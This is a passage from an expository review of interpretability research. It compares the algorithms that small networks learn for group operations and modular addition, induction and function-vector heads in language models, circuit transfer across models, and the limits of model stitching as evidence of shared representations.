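To check how common such neurons are, Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6. For each neuron, they searched all the subgroups (156 for S5 and 1,455 for S6) for the one whose cosets best accounted for its values. More than 99.2% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within them at all. Removing the neurons that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

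### Why the data fitted both descriptions

Much of the original evidence also fits the coset description. If the network scores each candidate by counting how many placements it shares with the right answer, the scores will follow the trace even though the network never multiplies matrices. With three books and a right answer of 231, the candidate 213 has one book in the right place and a trace of 1 in the matrix calculation, while 123 has none in the right place and a trace of 0.

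Stander and colleagues show that a function that is constant on cosets must be built from a limited set of irreducible representations. A researcher who looks for representations will therefore find them in the neurons of a coset network. Deleting the relevant components will damage a network whether its algorithm uses cosets or representations.

Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They also report patterns that the matrix algorithm doesn't explain, including the concentration on cosets. The output weights of neurons tied to the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with about zero for neurons that shared only a family of related subgroups. For one subgroup, the neurons used different representations in different runs, so the circuit recurred if we compare cosets but not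 if we compare representations.

They then changed the networks in ways that should have specific effects if the coset description is right. For example, flipping the sign of one input's contribution should prevent the cancellations, while flipping both should preserve them. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should help, because the neurons would no longer lose the negative cases. They observed all of these effects and considered the improvement from the absolute value especially strong evidence, since it would not be expected from the matrix algorithm.

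These tests were weaker than they seemed. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated them on networks trained to add modulo 53, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are zero alone and the whole group, so these networks can't be using the coset algorithm. The table compares their accuracy with the original results.

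| Change | S5 | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right encodings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Flip the signs of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had an effect in the same direction in both groups. Taking the absolute value reduced the loss in both, from 0.0711 to 0.0045 for addition. The tests could have refuted the coset description, but passing them is only weak evidence for it, because networks using another algorithm pass too. That weakness doesn't support the matrix description, which still lacks direct evidence for its multiplication step.

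### What both teams had missed

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had correctly identified properties of individual neurons without working out exactly how the neurons combine.

Their explanation is easiest to picture with three books. Removing the part that never changes reduces the 3 × 3 matrices to 2 × 2 matrices, which rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle, so each permutation shuffles the triangle's three corners. If the corners are at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and a permutation moves one of them, the distance of the result along a fixed direction, say (0.8, 0.6), can only be 0.80, 0.12 or −0.92.

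Each value occurs for exactly two of the six permutations, and those two form a coset. The value is also a weighted sum of the entries of a representation matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues call such a set of corners a ρ-set. They prove that a neuron's input has this form exactly when it has both properties reported earlier; neither property is enough alone.

For the standard representation of S5, the ρ-set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. If x and y are the inputs and z is a candidate answer, the neurons together compute a score of the form

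score(z) = −Σ [b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′] × ReLU[a · (b − b′)]

where the sum covers all 25 pairs of vectors b and b′, and a is now a fixed direction. If z is correct, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ moves nothing. The first bracket is then largest when b and b′ are the same vector, but in that case the second bracket is zero, so those pairs don't count. If z is wrong, some vectors land on different ones. The first bracket is then large for pairs whose second bracket can be positive, and the minus sign lowers the score.

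This also explains why networks learn the standard representation more often than the other representation with 4 × 4 matrices. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in its ρ-set. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so the circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

### What the proofs guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested the descriptions by using them to prove how accurate a network must be. They built an idealised network that follows the description exactly and calculated how far it scores the correct answer above the alternatives. They then calculated an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than this limit, the real network must also be right.

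Testing all 14,400 pairs of inputs would give the exact accuracy without any explanation of the network. The proof is useful as a test because it takes a shortcut that works only if the description is roughly correct. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input.

The ρ-set description guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks trained on S5. For roughly half, the guaranteed minimum was 0%, although the networks were accurate. Many of these networks departed from the description. In some, the direction a varied between neurons, and in others, some of the pairs of vectors were missing.

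The coset description alone guaranteed an accuracy of only 0% or higher for every network. Wu and colleagues caution that this isn't strong evidence against the description, because turning an informal description into a proof involves choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic.

All 100 networks had both properties that the earlier teams reported. This was good evidence that the properties were general, but very weak evidence that either team had described the algorithm correctly. Finding the properties in more networks couldn't settle which algorithm the networks used, and it didn't reveal that about half of them departed from the fuller description. Researchers made progress by asking how the neurons combine and by trying the causal tests on a network where the coset description had to be false.

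### The clock and the pizza

Addition modulo n raised the opposite problem, because the algorithms that different networks use may be more alike than they first seemed. A clock adds modulo 12, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had found networks that seemed to work like a clock. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/n and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then adds the angles and gives candidate c the score

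cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the right answer. This is the matrix algorithm of Chughtai and colleagues applied to rotations. Adding angles in this way requires multiplying quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, which attention can do.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks with a slightly different design use another method. These networks also place the numbers on a circle, but then take the midpoint between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on the same line through the centre as the midpoint of 0 and 1, and both pairs add up to 1. Each possible answer has its own line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. To work out which slice a midpoint is in, the network needs only absolute values, which ReLUs can easily provide. The score becomes

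|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it causes a characteristic weakness when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have a different sum from 2 and 8, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish the two sums. Networks reduce the problem by using several circles with different frequencies.

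Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one whose attention was fixed and uniform, both trained on addition modulo 59. In the network with fixed attention, changing either input's encoding had nearly the same effect on the output, as the pizza method implies. The similarity was 99.4%, compared with 33.4% in the network with ordinary attention. When they isolated one circle in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the resulting scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Increasing the strength of attention shifted networks from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at higher attention strengths.

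Both methods place numbers on circles, so a researcher who finds circles in a second network still can't tell which method it uses. Many networks may use neither. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers met the paper's strict standard for circular encodings, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. Zhong and colleagues left the non-circular algorithms for later work.

### One algorithm at a higher level

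McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks all follow one general plan. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder restricts the answer to one coset, and only 10 is in both.

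A neuron can pick out a coset if its frequency divides the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, a neuron with frequency 4 can respond equally to 0, 3, 6 and 9 and to nothing else. A neuron with frequency 5 responds most to 0, less to 5 and 7, and less again to 2 and 10. McCracken and colleagues call a set like 0, 2, 5, 7 and 10 an approximate coset. Combining neurons with several frequencies still narrows the answer down to one number.

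They tested networks with one to four layers and many training settings. Replacing the neurons with idealised waves usually preserved accuracy, and the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n, as their theory predicts. The exception was one-layer networks without a trainable encoding of the inputs, which learned about n/2 frequencies. When n was 66, networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets, which supports the comparison with the theorem.

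The definition of an approximate coset is very permissive, though. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about approximate cosets applies to any neuron that behaves like a wave. Finding approximate cosets in another network therefore adds little once we know that its neurons behave this way. The prediction about the number of frequencies is a better test because it could easily have failed.

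Most of the same researchers made a more specific claim later that year. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and pizza networks have nearly the same geometry. They model the input to a first-layer neuron as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ shift the two waves. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the neurons with a given frequency depend on only two quantities, which are the coordinates of the pizza method's midpoint, apart from a factor of two. The activations then fill a disc. If φ and ψ vary independently, the neurons preserve both original angles, and the activations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

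They trained 703 networks of each of four designs. The two shifts were usually close to equal in both kinds of transformer, but the networks that receive the two encodings side by side mostly produced a torus. They also downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within the group of neurons they examined. They conclude that the original clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice."

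The paper's appendix complicates this conclusion. It reports how far apart the designs were, using a statistic that is zero for identical distributions. For the neurons' preferred inputs, the two transformers were 0.034 apart, and each was between 0.17 and 0.20 from the torus network. But on the measure of whether both inputs affect the output equally, the transformers were 0.775 apart, which the paper's table labels a very strong difference. Some neurons in the ordinary transformer also contain a wave in a + b, which the simple model leaves out. The evidence for a shared geometry in the first layer is stronger than the evidence for an identical algorithm throughout.

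Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also count the torus network as an instance of the same universal structure, because a linear projection turns a torus into a disc. However, the projection discards information. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) are separate points on the torus but both fall at the centre of the disc.

Whether these networks share an algorithm depends partly on which of the levels of sameness described earlier a researcher means. The higher-level description can't replace the more detailed one for every purpose. When Zhong and colleagues left each network with a single circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between the inputs, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. A researcher can use the pizza formula to predict which sums will fail, but can't predict this from knowing only that both networks combine several frequencies.

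## Circuits found in many language models

The induction head is the component that researchers have found most often in language models trained on ordinary text rather than on a single mathematical task. It appears in models of very different sizes, but researchers have revised their account of what it does for the model.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Suppose a model reads these four unrelated tokens:

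kite, spoon, river, kite

Last time, "spoon" followed "kite", so a reader with nothing else to go on would guess "spoon" again. Two attention heads in different layers can make the same guess:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head working at "spoon" looks one token back and records in the residual stream that "kite" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head working at the second "kite" looks for a position with that record, and finds "spoon".
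3. The induction head copies "spoon" forward, which raises its score, or logit, as the next token.

An induction head follows the same steps whatever the tokens are. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore defined these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model can't predict from its knowledge of language. To qualify, a head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and must raise the logit of the token it attends to.

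Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and over the same period the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers called this ability in-context learning and measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. One-layer models, which can't chain two heads together, developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer was enough to form induction heads, one-layer models improved too. Removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

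Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of any size. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only medium and correlational for large ones, where they had not tried removing the heads. They argued that the mechanism was probably the same in large models because many measurements changed smoothly with size.

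"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also describes a possible common cause. At the point in training when induction heads form, models might be learning to combine layers, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible. Induction heads and in-context learning would then appear together in every model, and training more models would not show which mechanism produces in-context learning.

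### What the heads do in larger models

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the proposed role in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They defined in-context learning in the more common way, as picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Each prompt had ten worked examples, such as countries with their capitals, and then a new case.

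*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had already offered a rival explanation. It identified heads whose average output over many such prompts compactly encodes the task. To score a head, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer teach the task, replace the head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measure how much the model's preference for the right answer recovers.

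Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups. But the scores were related, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Someone who removes induction heads may therefore also remove heads that carry function vectors, and attribute the damage to the wrong mechanism.

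To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, researchers removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so the earlier results could be right for small models but not for large ones.

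The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because researchers select them by their effect on answers to few-example prompts but select induction heads by where those heads attend in random text. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by finding the heads on one set of tasks and testing them on others. The advantage also can't explain why removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random heads.

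The original measure, how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th and 500th tokens, gave a different result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. So induction heads do affect large models' predictions, but the term "in-context learning" had been used for two abilities that depend on different heads.

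The same attention head can be classified differently at different points in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. A researcher who compared an early checkpoint of one model with a late checkpoint of another could therefore mistake a difference in training stage for a difference in circuits.

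### Heads that attend to the previous token

Trott studied previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each size. For every head, Trott measured the average share of each token's attention that goes to the token just before it, using sentences from ten English stories.

In all four model sizes, strong previous-token attention appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve, fitted to the highest-scoring head in each of the 36 networks throughout training, explained 95% of the variation. Much of that variation is the rise itself, so any curve that rises at the right time would fit fairly well. The fit is therefore less informative than the timing of the rise, which was nearly the same in every network. Pythia's induction heads also appear at about step 1,000, as expected if they depend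 on previous-token heads.

Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and reached higher peaks. Part of the difference in peaks may come from taking the maximum over more heads, since Pythia-410M has 384 and Pythia-70M only 48. All the models learned from the same data, so the shared timing could partly reflect the training recipe.

Position was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, the heads usually formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and agreement between model sizes was low. A researcher who looked for a previous-token head where another seed had one could easily miss it.

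Trott did not test what the heads contribute to predictions. Their attention patterns show where they read from, but not what information they pass on or whether later layers use it. Two heads could have identical attention patterns even if one passes on the identity of the previous token and the other only whether that token was punctuation. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to examine what each head writes, or replace its output and see which predictions change.

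Attention heads that show the same pattern on one kind of text can behave differently on another. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that several influential heads in the language model GPT-J attend to the example answers in a prompt, as induction heads might. These heads don't show the induction pattern on random repeated tokens.

Previous-token heads are also an easy case, because their function is simple and useful for almost any text. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, looked for counterparts of every head. They trained 50 copies of each of their small models and five of each version of GPT2-small, using a different seed for each copy. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each of the other copies, then averaged these similarities.

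In one eight-layer model, the average score for a head's best match in another network was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and their heads also differed most from one another. This makes the layers harder to compare, because a head is easier to match when the other network has several similar heads in that layer. The score also cannot fall to zero, because the first token can attend only to itself and so every head has the same attention pattern there. Comparing each best match with a typical unrelated head in the same layer would show how much of the difference between layers is real.

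In the deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to influence the model more than their neighbours, so a head's failure to recur doesn't show that it is unimportant. Changing how training penalised large weights made heads considerably more stable across seeds. A circuit's chance of recurring therefore depends partly on a setting that may have little effect on the model's performance.

### From transformers to Mamba

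All these models are transformers, so their agreement might come from the architecture. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of 130 million parameters. Mamba carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token, rather than through attention heads, and it uses a short convolution to mix each token with the few before it.

They first trained SAEs on every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most closely with its own over a million tokens. They repeated the search in a Pythia model trained with a different random seed, and in a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

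| Where they looked for a match to each Pythia feature | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| Pythia model with a different seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAE | below 0.2 |

Retraining the SAE alone lowered the average from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Changing the model's seed lowered it by a further 0.081, and changing the architecture by only another 0.044. The 0.044 may be slightly too small, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so twice as many candidates for a match.

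More than a quarter of the Pythia features had a match with a correlation above 0.95, but the features with correlations close to 1 mostly responded to single tokens or something similarly simple. As the SAEs trained on random networks showed, such features need not reflect anything the model learned in training. Pairs of more complex features often had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8 even when both seemed to respond to the same theme, because they responded most strongly to different examples. Wang and colleagues therefore couldn't identify any feature as unique to one architecture.

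They then looked for an induction circuit in Mamba. In terms of the earlier example, they roughly ran the model on "kite, spoon, river, kite", and again with another word in place of "spoon". They then copied activations from the second run into one part of the first and checked whether the logit for "spoon" fell. It fell most when they copied the running state in layer 17 of 24. The information entered that state one token late, at "river", after the convolution had combined "kite" and "spoon".

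The Mamba circuit uses the same algorithm as the transformer circuit, but its components are quite different. Both models store a token together with the one before it and retrieve the pair when its first token reappears. Wang and colleagues expected to find something like induction, but that expectation could hardly have produced the one-token delay, because the transformer version has no such delay. They don't know why Mamba works this way.

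This recurrence is better evidence than finding the circuit in a transformer trained from another random seed. It rules out attention heads as the source of the agreement, and the researchers changed the model's activations instead of only reading them. Both models learned from the same text, but a circuit that works for any pair of tokens depends less on the content of that text than a feature for medicine would. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of the circuits is still qualitative, since they did not measure how similar the two are.

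### The same task in different words

A claim that two models share a circuit for a task assumes that each model has one circuit for it. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) checked this assumption within single models by testing whether a circuit found with one version of a task still works on another. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Another version of this task replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

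They judged a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour remains when only the circuit works normally. The rest of the model receives activations from an altered prompt. If m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the result when every component receives the altered activations. If the full model scores 5, the circuit 4 and nothing 1, faithfulness is 3/4, or 0.75. The score can fall below 0, and it can exceed 1 if the circuit prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

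Rai and colleagues built 32 versions of four tasks and tested them on GPT2-small, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each circuit contained the 5% of connections that seemed to matter most. For two versions i and j of a task, the shortfall was

faithfulness of j's own circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j

They counted the transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded a noise floor. To set the floor for each version, they resampled its 200 test prompts twice, measured the difference in its own circuit's faithfulness between the two samples, and repeated this 2,000 times. The floor was the 95th percentile of these differences. For each pair of versions, they used the larger floor.

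| Task | Pairs | Both directions work | One direction works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which item is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. Transfer between prompts with names and prompts with letters failed in both directions in all three models. In GPT2-small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on prompts with letters, compared with 0.83 for the circuit for letters. Rai and colleagues treat only the seven pairs that failed in both directions as strong evidence of different mechanisms. When transfer works in one direction, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap.

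The repeated-sequence task, which researchers use to study induction, passed every time, but its versions differed only in how much of the pattern the model had to match. None involved a change like the one from names to letters.

The failure rule allows for chance in the choice of test prompts but not in the search for the circuit. When Rai and colleagues found circuits separately from two halves of the same data, the overlap (connections in both circuits divided by connections in either) was only 0.58. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Random circuits of this size would overlap by 0.026. An overlap of about one half is therefore close to the most this method could produce, and some of the smaller shortfalls might disappear if the researchers repeated the search with new prompts.

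The rule is also lenient in that a circuit can't fail by scoring too high. In the Qwen model, a circuit found with eight boxes had a faithfulness of 1.98 on prompts with two boxes. This counts as a successful transfer, although the circuit exaggerates the model's preference instead of reproducing it.

A highly faithful circuit can also combine several mechanisms. In the Llama model, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and nearly all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. Faithful circuits for the "same" task in two models could therefore each combine several mechanisms, and those mechanisms might differ between the models.

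### Carrying a circuit to a larger model

The comparisons so far look for a circuit afresh in each model. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried mapped transfer. They start with a list of scores for how important each attention head and MLP in a small model is to a task. For the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, the list s has 528 entries. A matrix W converts it into a list of 700 scores for the 3-billion-parameter model:

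predicted scores = sW

To train W, they run the larger model on an altered prompt and partly restore each component's normal activation, restoring more for components with higher predicted scores. They adjust W until the output is close to normal, with a penalty for restoring too much. They then keep different fractions of the top-ranked components, measure faithfulness each time, and report the area under the resulting curve. An untrained random W scores 0.25.

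The matrix W has almost 370,000 adjustable entries, and researchers train them using the larger model's behaviour. If they train and test W on the same task, W could learn which components matter in the larger model without the small model contributing much. Testing W on a task that was not used in its training is more informative.

| Task | Map trained on the other tasks | Same map method, small model's scores shuffled | Circuit found directly in the larger model |
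|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the object | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Multiple choice | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Addition | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Subtraction | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

On average, the transferred circuits scored 0.44 and the directly found ones 0.38. This comparison overstates how well the transfer worked, because the direct method did little better than random on three of the tasks. The shuffled scores are a better control. On subtraction, shuffling removed the whole gain over 0.25, so the transfer depended on which of the small model's components were important. On the easy science questions, the score was still 0.40 after shuffling, which suggests that W had largely learned which components of the larger model are useful for many tasks. Matching components by their relative depth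 in the network gave 0.25 on every task.

Transfer was weaker between less similar models. On multiple choice, the best map from the 1-billion to the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.51, while direct search scored 1.02. Shao and colleagues report this as 50% recovery. Measured from the 0.25 that a random map scores, recovery was about 34%. The same correction lowers the reported recovery between the two smallest Qwen models from 28% to about 6%.

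A better specificity control would apply the map W to the small model's scores for the wrong task. If multiple-choice scores predicted the larger model's addition circuit as well as addition scores did, the map would be identifying generally useful components. Even if the map passed this test, it transfers only a ranking of components by importance, so it could show that corresponding heads matter for addition in both models but not that they perform the same step.

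## Joining half of one model to half of another

Shao and colleagues fitted a map between two models' lists of importance scores, whereas researchers who use model stitching fit a map between the models' activations. They run the first half of one network, translate its activations with a small trained layer, and feed the result into the second half of another network. The joined network can work perfectly even when the two networks don't represent the same information, so its success doesn't establish that they do.

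### The procedure and the original inference

Call the network that supplies the first half A (the sender) and the other one B (the receiver). Stitching has four steps:

1. Train A and B separately, then freeze their weights.
2. Choose a junction. Keep A's layers before it and B's layers after it.
3. Put a simple layer s between them and train only s, usually so that the joined network gives the right labels.
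4. Test the joined network on new inputs and compare it with B on its own.

For an input x, the joined network computes

B_late(s(A_early(x)))

and the stitching penalty is its error minus B's error. Image networks usually keep a list of numbers for each position in the picture. The standard stitch applies the same linear map to every list, so it can mix the numbers at one position but can't move information to another.

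Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. Their receiver was AlexNet, an early image classifier that mislabelled 43% of photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The error stayed at 43% when they replaced AlexNet's first layer with one from a network trained on photographs of places, and rose to 65% when they replaced the first five layers. Without a trained map at the junction, the error was over 99%. They concluded that the first several layers of different networks are "interchangeable, and hence equivalent", while deeper layers are more specific to a task.

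Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, found that a single affine layer (a linear map plus a constant) could match networks with different starting weights surprisingly well. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used stitching to test whether every network ends up with its own incompatible internals (the "snowflakes" view) or all successful networks end up with roughly the same ones (the "Anna Karenina" view, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families).

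The results favoured the "Anna Karenina" hypothesis that successful networks learn similar internal representations. Joining two networks with different starting weights, at any layer, reduced accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points. Joining a network trained without labels to one trained with them reduced it by at most about 5. Joining sometimes improved accuracy. A network trained on 10,000 images did better when its early layers were replaced with those of a network trained on 25,000.

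Bansal and colleagues preferred stitching to similarity scores such as CKA partly because a stitch can ignore irrelevant activations. Appending 1,000 random numbers to a layer's activations lowers CKA, but the stitch can discard them. A powerful enough stitch could also learn the task by itself, so they tested theirs with an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high, especially at later layers.

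That control rules out one way of succeeding without shared information, but it doesn't rule out a sender that has learned to solve the task from a different property of the input.

### A colour detector joined to a digit reader

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built such senders from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by adding coloured backgrounds. They made four versions:

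- Correlated: each digit has its own background colour, so either one gives away the label.
- Digit: the backgrounds are random, and the label is the digit.
- Colour: the digits are random, and the label is the background colour.
- Colour-Only: the picture is a plain patch of colour with no digit, and the label is the colour.

They trained networks on each version, used the Digit network as the receiver, and trained the stitch on Correlated pictures. At every junction they tried, the joined network was more accurate than the Digit network alone, whichever sender they used, including the one trained on plain patches. By the usual standard, a network that had learned only colours was fully compatible with one that had learned only shapes.

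The stitch could have succeeded by picking up the digits' shapes, since a network trained on colours may still pass shapes along in its early layers. Smith and colleagues therefore repeated the test without any shapes. They joined the Colour-Only network to a reader of ordinary grey digits, and trained and tested the stitch on plain colour patches. The joined network was 100% accurate at every junction, compared with the reader's 99.0% on its own digits.

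They also ran the test without a sender. They chose ten random points in activation space, one for each class, made thousands of noisy copies of each, and fed them through a stitch into the Digit network. This worked too, as did several combinations of larger networks. The table gives the first junction for the first row and the last junction for the ImageNet networks.

| Sender | Receiver | Test data | Joined accuracy | Receiver alone |
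|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-Only network | Digit network | Correlated pictures | 99.9% | 97.8% on the same pictures |
| Colour-Only network | Grey digit reader | Colour patches | 100% | 99.0% on grey digits |
| Clustered noise | ImageNet network | Clustered noise | 100% | 76.1% on photographs |
| ImageNet network | Birdsong classifier | Photographs, ten classes | 88.4% | 78.0% on birdsong |
| Network trained on stylised images | ImageNet network | Stylised images | 49.2% | 76.1% on photographs |

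Only the first row follows the original procedure, in which both networks can do the task. The other rows compare accuracy on different tasks, and ten flat colours are easier to tell apart than handwritten digits, so beating the receiver's own score means little. But the first row is open to the leakage objection and the second isn't, so neither experiment has the other's weakness.

A high score doesn't show that the sender's representation is better than the receiver's, either. Joining the Digit network to itself raised its accuracy on Correlated pictures from 97.8% to 99.5%, probably because the stitch had learned to use the colours. Swapping the roles in the first row also raised accuracy on Correlated pictures, from 68.6% for the Colour-Only network on its own to 98.5% with the Digit network as its sender. If accuracy gains measured quality, each network's early layers would be better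 than the other's.

### Why almost any clusters will do

Smith and colleagues think these stitches succeed mainly because the sender's activations form a separate cluster for each class, so the stitch only has to map each cluster to a region that the receiver already labels correctly.

Suppose a colour network's activations are close to (1, 0) for red patches and (0, 1) for green ones. The digit reader labels points near (2, 1) as a 0 and points near (1, 3) as a 1. The stitch

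s(u, v) = (2u + v, u + 3v)

sends red to (2, 1) and green to (1, 3), so the reader calls red patches 0 and green ones 1. Reversing the labels is just as easy, with s(u, v) = (u + 2v, 3u + v).

This also works with more classes. A linear map can send the cluster centres to any targets if the centres are linearly independent, and random centres almost certainly are when there are no more classes than numbers in the list. At the last junction, the ImageNet network (a ResNet-50) has 2,048 numbers for 1,000 classes, so the result with clustered noise was almost guaranteed as long as the clusters were tight.

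When Smith and colleagues loosened the clusters, accuracy on the digit reader fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. The reader's own accuracy was 98%, between those two figures, so they could make the penalty positive or negative by changing the amount of noise. In another test, they joined a digit network to itself and trained the stitch with every label moved up by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. At the later junctions, the joined network was about as accurate on the shifted labels as the original was on the correct ones.

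This explanation fits late layers better than early ones. Clustered noise scored below 5% at the ImageNet network's first two junctions. Longer training might have helped, but early layers also need patterns spread across the picture, and a stitch that treats every position alike can't easily build those from noise. The stitch also has no neat clusters to relabel before the network has separated photographs into classes. Lenc and Vedaldi's early-layer results are therefore probably better evidence of shared information than success near the output.

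The untrained control can also miss the problem if researchers run it on different data. With colour patches as input, an untrained sender joined to the grey digit reader was also 100% accurate, because colours stay distinct even after passing through random layers. Running the control on the patches would have shown that 100% was the null baseline. The high penalty that Bansal and colleagues found for an untrained network on photographs couldn't have shown this.

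### Matching activations instead of labels

One repair is to change the stitch's training target. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compare the usual method, task loss matching, with direct matching. In direct matching, the stitch learns to reproduce the activations that B's own early layers give for the same input, by minimising the average of

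‖s(A_early(x)) − B_early(x)‖

without using the labels.

They tested both methods against two requirements. Within one network, the layer most similar to a given layer should be that layer itself. Between two networks that differ only in their starting weights, the most similar layer should be the one at the same position. The table shows how often joined accuracy identified the right layer in ResNet-18, a common image network, and in a small vision transformer.

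| Training target | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Receiver's activations | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
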